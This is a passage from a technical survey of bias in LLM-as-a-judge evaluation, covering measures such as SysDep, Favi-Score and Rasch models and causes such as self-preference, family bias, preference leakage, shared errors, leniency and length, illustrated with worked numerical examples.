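von Däniken and colleagues estimate the curves with isotonic regression, which finds the never-decreasing function that fits the human scores with the least squared error. It puts the outputs in order of judge score, and wherever the human scores fall as the judge scores rise, it replaces them with their average. For judge scores of 1, 2 and 3 and human scores of 2, 4 and 3, the fitted values are 2, 3.5 and 3.5. The researchers refit each curve on 200 bootstrap samples and average the results.

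### Results on translation systems

The data come from the 2023 WMT competition. Experts marked the errors in each translation, and each error subtracted points according to its severity, so a perfect translation scores 0 and worse ones score below 0. For Chinese to English, each of 15 systems had automatic scores for 1,976 passages and expert scores for 1,177 of them.

XCOMET, a trained metric, correlated best with human ratings in that competition. But an XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human score of -5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT, the best system, and -10.2 for NLLB-Greedy, the worst. The table also includes GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that prompts GPT-4 to find translation errors.

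| System | Human average | Human rank | XCOMET rank | XCOMET deviation | GEMBA rank | GEMBA deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | -2.100 | 1 | 2 | -0.820 | 2 | -0.319 |
| GPT4-5shot | -2.305 | 2 | 1 | -0.494 | 1 | 0.106 |
| ONLINE-A | -3.785 | 6 | 8 | -0.027 | 8 | -0.053 |
| ONLINE-M | -5.433 | 12 | 15 | 0.526 | 12 | 0.534 |
| ANVITA | -6.078 | 13 | 13 | 1.475 | 13 | 1.234 |
| NLLB-MBR-BLEU | -6.360 | 14 | 14 | 1.634 | 15 | 0.981 |
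| NLLB-Greedy | -6.574 | 15 | 12 | 1.996 | 14 | 1.262 |

XCOMET's deviations run from -0.820 to 1.996, so its SysDep is 2.816. NLLB-Greedy, the most overrated system, rises from 15th place to 12th. A system's rank also depends on the deviations of other systems. ONLINE-A has the smallest XCOMET deviation but still loses two places, because XCOMET overrates two systems just below it.

GEMBA's SysDep is 1.58, the lowest of the scorers tested on this language pair. GEMBA still ranks some systems in the wrong order, but only where their average human ratings differ by less than a quarter of a point.

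Some of these differences could be noise. To check this, von Däniken and colleagues randomly split a single system's ratings into halves ten times and computed SysDep as if the 20 halves were 20 systems. They repeated this for every system and kept the largest result.

| Language pair | XCOMET, between systems | XCOMET, within one system | GEMBA, between systems | GEMBA, within one system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
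| Chinese–English | 2.82 | 0.68 | 1.58 | 0.88 |
| Hebrew–English | 1.53 | 0.71 | 1.48 | 0.93 |
| English–German | 2.83 | 2.44 | 2.57 | 2.89 |

For Chinese–English and Hebrew–English, every scorer's SysDep between systems was well above the highest value from the split halves. For English–German, GEMBA failed the check, with a SysDep of 2.57 between systems and 2.89 within one system. Two versions of the metric MetricX-23 also failed. Experts had rated only 460 passages per system for that pair, and the check is strict because it uses half-sized samples and keeps the worst case. GEMBA may still treat the English–German systems differently, but its SysDep there isn't evidence that it does.

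### A fair judge can have a high SysDep

Suppose a yes/no judge approves 80% of good outputs and rejects 80% of bad ones, whichever system wrote them, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. It scores equal numbers of outputs from two systems, one with 90% good outputs and one with 50%.

The judge approves $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$ of the first system's outputs and 50% of the second's. Across both systems, 70% of the outputs are good. The share of good outputs is $0.56/0.62 = 90.3\%$ among those the judge approves and $0.14/0.38 = 36.8\%$ among those it rejects. These two percentages are $f_G$.

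| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Truly good | 0.900 | 0.500 |
| Approved by the judge | 0.740 | 0.500 |
| Converted with $f_G$ | 0.764 | 0.636 |
| Expected deviation | -0.136 | 0.136 |

SysDep is 0.27, more than two thirds of the real gap between the systems, even though the judge treats them identically. This happens because $f_G$ assumes that an approved output is equally likely to be good whichever system wrote it. In fact, 97% of the first system's approved outputs are good, compared with 80% of the second's, because the first system produces fewer bad outputs for the judge to approve by mistake.

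A rough rule follows from the same arithmetic. If the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the human scores, and the line is the same for every system, the conversion multiplies each gap between systems by $r^2$, where $r$ is the pooled Pearson correlation. The rest of the gap becomes SysDep:

$$\text{SysDep} = (1 - r^2)\,(\max_i \bar{z}_i - \min_i \bar{z}_i)$$

In the yes/no example, $r^2$ is 0.32, which again gives $0.68 \times 0.4 = 0.27$. A fair but inaccurate judge therefore seems to underrate good systems and overrate bad ones.

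XCOMET's deviations mostly follow this pattern. Its correlation with human scores on the Chinese–English data was 0.65, and the systems' human averages span 4.47 points. A perfectly fair metric with that correlation would have a SysDep of about 2.6, compared with the 2.8 observed. The 2.6 is probably too high, because noise in the human ratings lowers $r$ but largely cancels out in the systems' averages. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.7, the fair metric's SysDep would be about 1.8. Much of XCOMET's SysDep may therefore reflect limited accuracy on single translations rather than unequal treatment of systems. A metric that assigned random scores to all systems alike would have a SysDep of about 4.47, close to BLEU's 4.23.

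The split-half check can't detect this problem. Two random halves of one system's output are about equally good, so comparing them doesn't produce the effect that inflates SysDep.

*A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) uses a measure with the same weakness. The measure is a judge's precision on one model minus its overall precision, where precision is the share of approved answers that are correct. In the example above, this gives +0.07 for the first system and -0.10 for the second, so the judge would seem to approve the weaker system too readily.

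### What unequal treatment means

SysDep is based on the human score that corresponds to a given judge score. Testing for unequal treatment works in the opposite direction, by checking whether the judge gives two outputs of equal quality different scores depending on which system wrote them.

Psychologists call the absence of such differences measurement invariance. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use the concept to argue against reading a language model's scores on human personality tests as if they were a person's. Applied to a judge, with $q$ for an output's true quality, the condition is

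$$F(x \mid q, \text{system } i) = F(x \mid q)$$

where $F$ is the distribution of the judge's scores. Once the quality of an output is known, its author should make no difference to the score. The yes/no judge meets this condition exactly.

Even a slight difference in how a judge treats two systems can distort their comparison more than a large SysDep from a fair judge. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers a new version of a system that passes 65% of tasks, two points more than the old one. If the judge is three points less sensitive to the new version's good outputs, the measured change is -0.25 points instead of +2. The figures imply that Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) is 0.85 for the old version. The judge therefore shrinks the two-point gain to $0.85 \times 2 = 1.7$ points, and its lower sensitivity to the new version subtracts $0.03 \times 65 = 1.95$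 points, however many tasks are scored.

The fair yes/no judge shrinks the gap between its two systems from 40 points to 24 but can't reverse it. A fair judge whose scores rise in a straight line with quality can't reverse a gap either, except by chance. So reversals of large gaps are better evidence of unequal treatment than SysDep is. XCOMET gives NLLB-Greedy a higher average than ONLINE-M, although people scored NLLB-Greedy 1.14 points lower. The English–German results also suggest unequal treatment. People scored AIRC by far the lowest there, at -14.2, so a fair metric should seem to overrate it most. But XCOMET's deviation is only 0.57 for AIRC, compared with 1.79 for NLLB-MBR-BLEU, which people scored at -10.8. XCOMET probably favours the two NLLB systems. GEMBA's largest English–German deviation is for AIRC, as the rule predicts for a fair judge.

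One can also compare two systems that people rate almost equally, since the accuracy effect is then nearly the same for both. GPT-4 is the model behind GEMBA and was also one of the translation systems. On all three language pairs, GEMBA's deviation is higher for GPT-4 than for the system closest to it in human score, by 0.43 on Chinese–English, 0.46 on Hebrew–English and 0.47 on English–German. Each difference could be due to chance, but together they are weak evidence that GEMBA is lenient with GPT-4's translations.

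The most direct test compares the judge's average scores for outputs from different systems that have the same human score. This test is also biased, because human scores are noisy. Suppose one system averages a point higher than another, and the human scores have a reliability of 0.7 within each system. If an output from each system has the same human score, the better system's output has an expected true quality $0.3 \times 1 = 0.3$ points higher. A fair judge will therefore seem to favour the better system in this test, whereas its expected deviations make it seem to favour the worse one. If a system looks overrated in both tests, neither bias alone can explain the result.

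### Favouritism in pairwise verdicts

A judge that compares outputs directly gives no scores to convert, but its verdicts can still favour one system. *Favi-Score* (von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues, 2024) measures this by counting the errors that favour each system. The table shows one of the paper's examples, with 1,000 comparisons of systems A and B.

| Human verdict | Metric: A better | Metric: tie | Metric: B better |
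|---|---|---|---|
| A better | 360 | 180 | 60 |
| Tie | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| B better | 90 | 90 | 120 |

The metric disagrees with people in 480 comparisons. Each error gets a weight equal to its effect on A's winning margin. Turning a win for B into a win for A counts as +2, because A gains a win and B loses one. Turning a tie into a win for A, or a win for B into a tie, counts as +1. The same errors in B's favour are negative. The Favi-Score is the average weight per error:

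$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{m,n} W_{mn} C_{mn} = \frac{\text{metric's margin} - \text{human margin}}{E}$$

$C_{mn}$ is the number of comparisons with human verdict $m$ and metric verdict $n$, $W_{mn}$ is their weight, and $E$ is the number of errors. In the example, people prefer A in 600 comparisons and B in 300, while the metric scores A higher in 470 and B higher in 220. A's margin therefore falls from 300 to 250, and $\Phi = -50/480 = -0.10$, which is a slight lean towards B on a scale from -2 to 2.

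If $\Phi$ is zero, the metric's margin equals the human one, so the metric must pick the same winner, however many single verdicts it gets wrong. The paper's main finding is that this balance of errors matters for rankings. In tests on chatbots, summarization and translation, Favi-Scores tended to be larger for pairs of systems where the metric picked the wrong overall winner. The relation was weak, with a Spearman correlation of -0.25 between the size of the score and picking the right winner. The score's correlation with accuracy on single comparisons was close to zero (-0.01), so it adds information to what accuracy provides.

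The score can also detect bias that doesn't change the ranking. On English–German translations from 2022, the trained metric COMET-22 was biased against the system M2M100, but people also ranked that system last, so the bias didn't change its position. Bias can also inflate the margin between two systems without changing the winner. People preferred Online-W to JDExploreAcademy in 24.1% of comparisons and JDExploreAcademy to Online-W in 18.6%. For COMET-22 the figures were 57.5% and 42.2%, a margin nearly three times as large, so a significance test would exaggerate how certain the win is.

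The Favi-Score has the same problem as SysDep when one system is much better than the other. Suppose A is better in 70 of 100 comparisons and B in 30, and a judge gets 80% of each group right. It makes 14 errors in B's favour and 6 in A's, so $\Phi = 2 \times (6-14)/20 = -0.8$. That looks like strong favouritism towards B, although the judge is equally accurate whichever system is better. A judge with 10 errors on each side would have a $\Phi$ of zero, but it would be wrong in 14% of the comparisons where A is better and 33% of those where B is. Anyone using the score should therefore also report these two error rates.

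$\Phi$ is also an average per error, so it doesn't show how much the errors change the final result. At a score of -0.1, 10 errors shift the margin by one comparison and 1,000 errors shift it by 100. With one error, $\Phi$ can only be ±1 or ±2.

### Rasch models and judge severity

Exam boards have long had to deal with strict and lenient graders, and researchers now apply the same statistical models to LLM judges. The many-facet Rasch model describes the odds that judge $r$ gives an output the score $c$ instead of the next lower one:

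$$\log \frac{P(c)}{P(c-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha_r - t_c$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the output, $\delta$ is how hard it is to score high on the dimension, $\alpha_r$ is the judge's severity and $t_c$ is the extra difficulty of reaching score $c$. Software estimates all of them together from a table of ratings. Because the model works with odds, the step from 1 to 2 doesn't have to be as large as the step from 4 to 5.

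Judges with similar correlations to human scores can differ widely in severity. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade student essays. On 977 Portuguese essays with a 1,000-point scale, the harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart, but the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

If one judge scores every system, its severity lowers all the averages equally and can't change the ranking. But *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that when different judges score different systems, a system with a lenient judge could outrank a better one with a strict judge unless the analysis accounts for severity. Estimating the difference in severity requires some outputs that both judges have scored.

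The same thing can happen by accident when a provider updates a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judge versions, and severity changed in all five, by up to 133 points. Someone who scored last year's system with the old version and this year's with the new one could mistake the change in severity for progress or decline. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes.

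Severity is a single number per judge, so it can't represent a judge that is strict with one system and lenient with another. That takes an interaction term, $\beta_{rg}$, for judge $r$ and system $g$:

$$\log \frac{P(c)}{P(c-1)} = \theta - \delta - \alpha_r - t_c - \beta_{rg}$$

If $\beta_{rg}$ is -0.5, the odds that the judge moves that system's outputs up to the next score are $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times what they would be if $\beta_{rg}$ were zero. Checking whether $\beta_{rg}$ differs from zero is a test of measurement invariance.

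*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) demonstrates such a test on social media comments written by people, rather than on AI systems. Nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered ten questions about how hateful each comment was. The researchers fixed the comments' hatefulness and the questions' difficulty at values estimated from human ratings, so any remaining difference came from the models. They then added interaction terms for the group that a comment targeted. Of 126 combinations of model and group, 82 had a significant interaction, while chance would produce about 13 even at a 10% threshold. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than the models' overall severity would predict. In a separate model with an interaction for each question, 30 of 90 terms were significant. Because the test of target groups used almost 6,000 comments,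 even small interactions can be significant, so the size of the interactions matters more than how many are significant.

This design needs human ratings to fix the scale. Without them, if every judge is too generous to a system, the model can't distinguish that generosity from higher quality, and the estimate of $\theta$ is too high. Cong and colleagues fitted a Rasch model to their judges' SummEval ratings, with no human ratings and no term for each combination of judge and system. Its estimates of the summaries' quality had a Spearman correlation of 0.37 with those from their separate model of the human ratings. The correlation rose to 0.69 when they used only the expert raters and the judges with at least 7 billion parameters. Some of the remaining disagreement could come from systems that all the judges overrate, but the model can't separate this from other errors.

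Item response models are a broader family that includes the Rasch model. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use one that also estimates discrimination, or how sharply the scores respond to differences in quality:

$$P(\text{score} \geq k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b_k)}}$$

Here $a$ is the discrimination and $b_k$ is the quality at which an output has an even chance of scoring at least $k$. The study gave seven judges four versions of each prompt (the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms) and estimated $a$ and $b_k$ separately for each version. No judge met the study's standards for consistency and reliability on every task. GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency on SummEval, but its measurements of coherence changed too much with the prompt's wording. Fitting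 the same statistical model with separate values of $a$ and $b_k$ for each scored system, instead of each prompt version, could test whether a judge treats systems unequally. A difference in $b_k$ would mean that the judge is stricter with one system, and a difference in $a$ would mean that it separates one system's good and bad outputs less sharply.

### Comparing several judges on the same systems

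Two studies from September 2026 measure the interaction between judge and system by having several judges evaluate the same systems. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour models from their own family. Judges from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families compared answers from smaller models of all four, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 verdicts. The share of support that judge family $j$ gives candidate family $c$ is

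$$P(j,c) = \mu + a_j + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is how strong the candidates are in general and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the interaction.

Comparing different judges' support for the same candidate is a better test of whether a judge overrates its own family than comparing one judge's support for different candidates. Qwen's answers got 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the other three judges, while Yi's got 49.7% from the Yi judge and 42.1% from the others. The lift is 7.6 points for both, and it was positive for all four families, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others is a worse test because, across the four families, the result correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' strength. Qwen, whose answers were the best, looks very biased by that measure, at 0.160, while Yi, whose answers were the worst, looks unbiased,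 at -0.004.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asks how much such interactions limit a benchmark. Nine judges scored 42 systems, which were 14 models with three prompts each, on a scale of 0 to 5. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance of the systems' true averages and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance of the judge-by-system interaction. With one judge and unlimited test questions, the reliability of the systems' scores can't exceed

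$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

because more questions average out other errors but not the judge's leaning towards particular systems. For the six current judges in the panel, this ceiling was between 0.798 and 0.929, depending on the set of questions. At 0.798, the interaction variance is a quarter as large as the variance between the systems. Adding three other judges, one of them deliberately weak and one outdated, lowered the ceilings to between 0.600 and 0.792.

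The ceiling rose to 0.986 when the judges chose between a system's answer and a fixed opponent's instead of giving scores. This result is based on only 11 systems and four judges, but its 95% interval, 0.934 to 1.000, lies above all the ceilings for scoring. However, pairwise judging favored the answer shown first, raising a system's win rate by 8.6 points on average and by 25 points for one system. The verdicts are therefore comparable only if the judges see both orders.

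Both methods detect only biases that differ between judges. If every judge overrates a system by the same amount, the error goes into $b_c$ or $\sigma_s^2$ and counts as quality. Awuni and colleagues partly addressed this by collecting human verdicts on 400 of the comparisons. Adding them to the analysis hardly changed the family effect. But the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the comparisons, so their verdicts are a weak check on any smaller error that the judges share.

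## Why a judge treats systems differently

Some systems get scores that are too high or too low from most judges, while others get them only from particular judges. Proposed causes include bias towards related models, gaps in the judge's knowledge, a preference for certain styles, and leniency.

### Systems that most judges misjudge

Gera and colleagues measured how far judges over- or underrate particular systems. They used responses from 63 systems to the same 500 difficult prompts. The 48 judge set-ups were ten language models with four prompt formats each, and eight reward models, which are trained to give a response a single score.

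For each pair of systems, the judge's win rate $WR_J(a,b)$ is the share of prompts on which it scored system $a$ above system $b$, ignoring ties. The human win rate $WR_H(a,b)$ comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. The judge's bias towards $a$ is the average difference over the set $S_a$ of its opponents:

$$B_a = \frac{1}{|S_a|}\sum_{b \in S_a} \big(WR_J(a,b) - WR_H(a,b)\big)$$

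If a system beats two opponents 60% and 50% of the time according to people, but 75% and 55% according to the judge, the bias is 10 points.

Some judges exaggerate the differences between systems. When people preferred the stronger system about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B tended to prefer it more than 90% of the time. This exaggeration alone produces a positive bias towards strong systems and a negative bias towards weak ones. Gera and colleagues therefore fitted a curve to each judge's win rates and measured bias as the distance from that curve.

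Even with this correction, most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. They underrated GPT-4-0613, which humans ranked 27th but which had a median rank of 38 among the judges. Judges whose biases varied more from system to system tended to rank the systems less accurately ($r = -0.56$).

Some of this may not be bias, because the human votes were on different prompts from the judges' 500, and Athene-70B may have done better on the judges' prompts. If the bias is real, self-preference can't fully explain it, because judges from several developers showed it. Some judges did overrate the system built on their own model, but not consistently across prompt formats.

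### Self-preference

In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* reported that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher.

One possible reason is that a model recognizes its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this on 2,000 news articles summarized by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. Each model compared one of its own summaries with one from another source, picking the better one and, in a separate prompt, the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose with it.

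The researchers also labelled each summary with its author's name and sometimes swapped the labels. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred whichever summary carried its own name. Swapping the labels made no clear difference on the other dataset, or for Llama 2 on either.

These experiments don't prove that recognition causes the preference. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, showed the same linear relationship between recognition and preference. That would happen if recognition caused the preference, but also if fine-tuning changed something else that affects both. For example, fine-tuning on recognition made the models more confident in all their pairwise choices.

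A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, separated the two explanations by using maths, coding and factual questions with checkable answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On maths problems where only one of the two answers was right, Qwen2.5-72B was correct in 96.6% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

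Even that 86% may not be favouritism, because a model that can't solve a problem may not recognize the correct solution either. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model, while keeping the opposing answer the same. If the judge chooses the replacement just as often, its mistake doesn't depend on who wrote the answer.

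| Judge and task | Chooses its own inferior answer (%) | Chooses another model's inferior answer (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, following instructions | 37.6 | 32.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1 | 34.1 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2 | 70.0 | -22.8 |

The middle column of percentages is calculated from the other two, which the researchers report. On average, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to weak judging. This average covers widely varying results, including reductions of more than 100%, where the judge chose another model's inferior answer more often than its own. For Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions, more than a third of the effect remained. GPT-4's apparent self-preference on summaries reversed, but GPT-5 labelled which summaries were inferior, and those labels may be wrong.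 The maths result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 problems.

Chen and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the new baseline, found mixed effects, including an increase for Qwen models.

Raw score comparisons are no more reliable for measuring self-preference in newer judges than in older ones. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own outputs 1.09 points higher than other models' and GPT-5.5 scored its own 0.86 higher, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other differences.

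### Model families and training data

A judge can favour a related model even when it doesn't score its own output. Awuni and colleagues found that judges gave models from their own family an average of 6.7 percentage points of extra support. By comparison, the median gap between adjacent models in the top ten of one version of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points.

Familiar text may explain much of the family effect. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word), and on average the judges assigned about twice the probability to tokens in their own family's answers as to tokens in other answers. Adding this difference to a statistical model that already included quality, length and similarity of style reduced the family effect by 61%. This correlation doesn't prove that judges reward predictability. The researchers also calculated the probabilities from only the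 first 400 characters of each answer, so a fuller measure might explain more or less of the effect.

Training an unrelated model on a judge's outputs can make that model resemble the judge. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate copy of Mistral-7B and of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers, then had the same three models judge the trained copies.

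The leakage score compares two teacher models, each acting as a judge, and their students. For each student, it takes the win rate under the student's own teacher and measures how far this is above the student's average win rate under the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. The score is the average of the two students' results. If each student wins 60% of the time when its own teacher is the judge and 40% with the other, the score is $(60-50)/50 = 20\%$.

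| Teachers | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | -0.1% | 1.7% |

The near-zero scores in the last row don't prove that GPT-4o and Llama are fair judges, because the score would also be zero if both favoured the same student to the same extent.

Leakage was weaker when the judge and the teacher were different models from the same family. With Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as judges, and to 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. An evaluator who avoids judges from the same company as a candidate could still miss this problem, because developers often don't disclose whose outputs they trained on.

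The judges did no better than chance at identifying their students' answers, so recognition doesn't seem to be the cause here. The students had still picked up distinctive features, since a small trained classifier could tell the three apart 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. Rewriting everything with one model also makes the answers more alike in general, so these figures may overstate the role of style.

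### Errors that the judge shares

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' answers to multiple-choice questions overlap:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models choose the same option, averaged over the questions. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. If two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.6^2 + 0.4^2/3 \approx 0.41$. If they agree on 70% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is 0.49.

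Nine judges marked free-form answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Controlling for the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice version reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but all were still significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B was less accurate on the multiple-choice version (41% compared with 51%).

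Goel and colleagues use the term "affinity bias" for a judge's tendency to give higher scores to systems similar to itself, after the tendency of interviewers to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge could produce the same result without any preference for similar systems. Suppose a judge answers 80% of questions correctly and approves any answer that matches its own, and two systems each answer 60% correctly. The judge will give a higher score to the system whose answers match its own more often, even though both are equally accurate.

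| Share of all questions | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and candidate both right | 55% | 55% |
| Only the candidate right | 5% | 5% |
| Only the judge right | 25% | 25% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 12% | 3% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3% | 12% |
| Approved by the judge | 67% | 58% |

The judge applies the same rule to both candidates, but X scores nine points higher than Y because it makes more of the same mistakes as the judge. The judge marks 92.5% of Y's wrong answers as wrong but only 70% of X's, so its verdicts are also less accurate for X.

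Real judges do more than compare answers, but their accuracy still depends on what they know. Chen and colleagues found that models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations of 0.80 for maths, 0.71 for factual questions and 0.90 for code. A stronger judge therefore has fewer blind spots. However, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so the remaining blind spots may be harder to avoid by switching judges.

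Shared errors also limit the benefit of combining verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) took the majority verdict from repeated runs of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B. Accuracy rose only from 46.3% with one verdict to 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, because the model usually repeated its mistakes. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, the majority vote of five judges had a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.778 with the human ranking, below the 0.889 of the two best judges, though with nine systems this is a difference of only two pairs of systems.

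### Errors that are hard to catch

A judge that is given the correct answer needs much less knowledge of its own, but some errors are still easier to catch than others. In *Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024), 11 language models and two simple text-matching rules judged the answers of nine "exam-taker" models to 400 trivia questions. The language-model judges saw the reference answers, and human markers agreed almost perfectly with each other, so there was little doubt about the right verdict.

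The researchers classified the errors in 900 answers from a small Llama model. GPT-4 Turbo caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were too vague. Llama-3 70B caught 96.6% and 23.3%, respectively. One vague answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers that identify the last three.

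The judge's accuracy on a system therefore depends on which mistakes that system makes. If 90% of a system's wrong answers name the wrong thing and 10% are vague, GPT-4 Turbo would catch about 92% of them. If half are vague, it would catch only 66%. The second system would get a higher score than it deserves, and the judge's verdicts on its individual answers would be less reliable.

*RankJudge* (2026) tested 21 judges on conversations with deliberately introduced failures. The weaker judges were much better at detecting some types of failure than others.

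### Leniency

Suppose a judge approves every correct answer and 30% of wrong ones. A system that is right 50% of the time gets a score of $50 + 0.3 \times 50 = 65\%$, and one that is right 90% of the time gets $90 + 0.3 \times 10 = 93\%$. The weaker system gains 15 points and the stronger one only 3, because the weaker system has more wrong answers that the judge can approve. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 28.

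Thakur and colleagues describe leniency with two numbers. The judge gives the right verdict with probability $P_c$. Otherwise it ignores the answer's quality and says "correct" with probability $P_+$. A system with true accuracy $a$ then gets a score of

$$s = P_c\,a + (1-P_c)\,P_+$$

and the score exceeds the true accuracy by

$$s - a = (1-P_c)(P_+ - a)$$

The judge overrates systems whose accuracy is below $P_+$ and underrates those above it. The last two columns show the formula's results for two invented systems, using the study's estimates for four judges.

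| Judge | $P_c$ | $P_+$ | Score if 50% accurate | Score if 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 66.7% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.87 | 0.90 | 55.2% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.87 | 0.69 | 52.5% | 87.3% |
| JudgeLM-7B | 0.68 | 0.19 | 40.1% | 67.3% |

Most judges in the study, though not JudgeLM-7B, had a $P_+$ well above 0.5, so they tended to approve answers when they failed to judge them properly. Under the formula, a judge can also overrate some systems and underrate others without treating them differently. Thakur and colleagues found that Gemma 2B did both, which a $P_+$ between the systems' accuracies could explain.

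A constant level of leniency shrinks the gaps between systems' scores without changing their order, as long as $P_c$ is positive. This helps explain why Mistral 7B ranked the nine exam-takers almost exactly as people did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.98, even though its individual verdicts were much less accurate than GPT-4 Turbo's. But the leniency model assumes that all wrong answers are equally easy to catch, which the results for vague answers contradict. If one system gives more vague answers than another, the judge is effectively more lenient with it, and the order can change.

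The order can also change when the judge uses more than two scores. *LLMs Judging LLMs* shows that if a judge behaves consistently towards all candidates, two-level scores are enough to recover their ranking, but scores with three or more levels are not always enough. Suppose outputs deserve 0, 1 or 2 points, and a judge gives 2 points to everything that deserves at least 1. Half of system A's outputs deserve 2 and half deserve 0, so its true average is 1.0. For system B, 90% of outputs deserve 1 and 10% deserve 0, so its true average is 0.9. The judge gives A an average of 1.0 and B an average of 1.8, which reverses their order.

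Leniency doesn't explain why agreement was lower on better systems in the 2023 summarization study. For the judge that approves all correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, the correlation between its verdicts and the truth is higher on the stronger system (0.82) than on the weaker one (0.73).

### Length, format and style

If a judge rewards length, it will overrate systems that write long answers. Suppose its score is

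$$x = q + \lambda L + e$$

where $q$ is the output's quality, $L$ its length, $\lambda$ the reward for length and $e$ other errors. If the judge adds 0.2 points per 100 words, a system that averages 300 words gains 0.4 points on one that averages 100.

The effect on agreement within a system can be much smaller. Suppose that within a system, $q$ and $e$ both have a standard deviation of 0.5, length has a standard deviation of 100 words, and the three are unrelated. The reward for length then lowers the correlation between the judge's score and quality only from 0.71 to 0.68. A judge could therefore pass validation on one system's outputs and still give a misleading comparison between that system and a wordier one.

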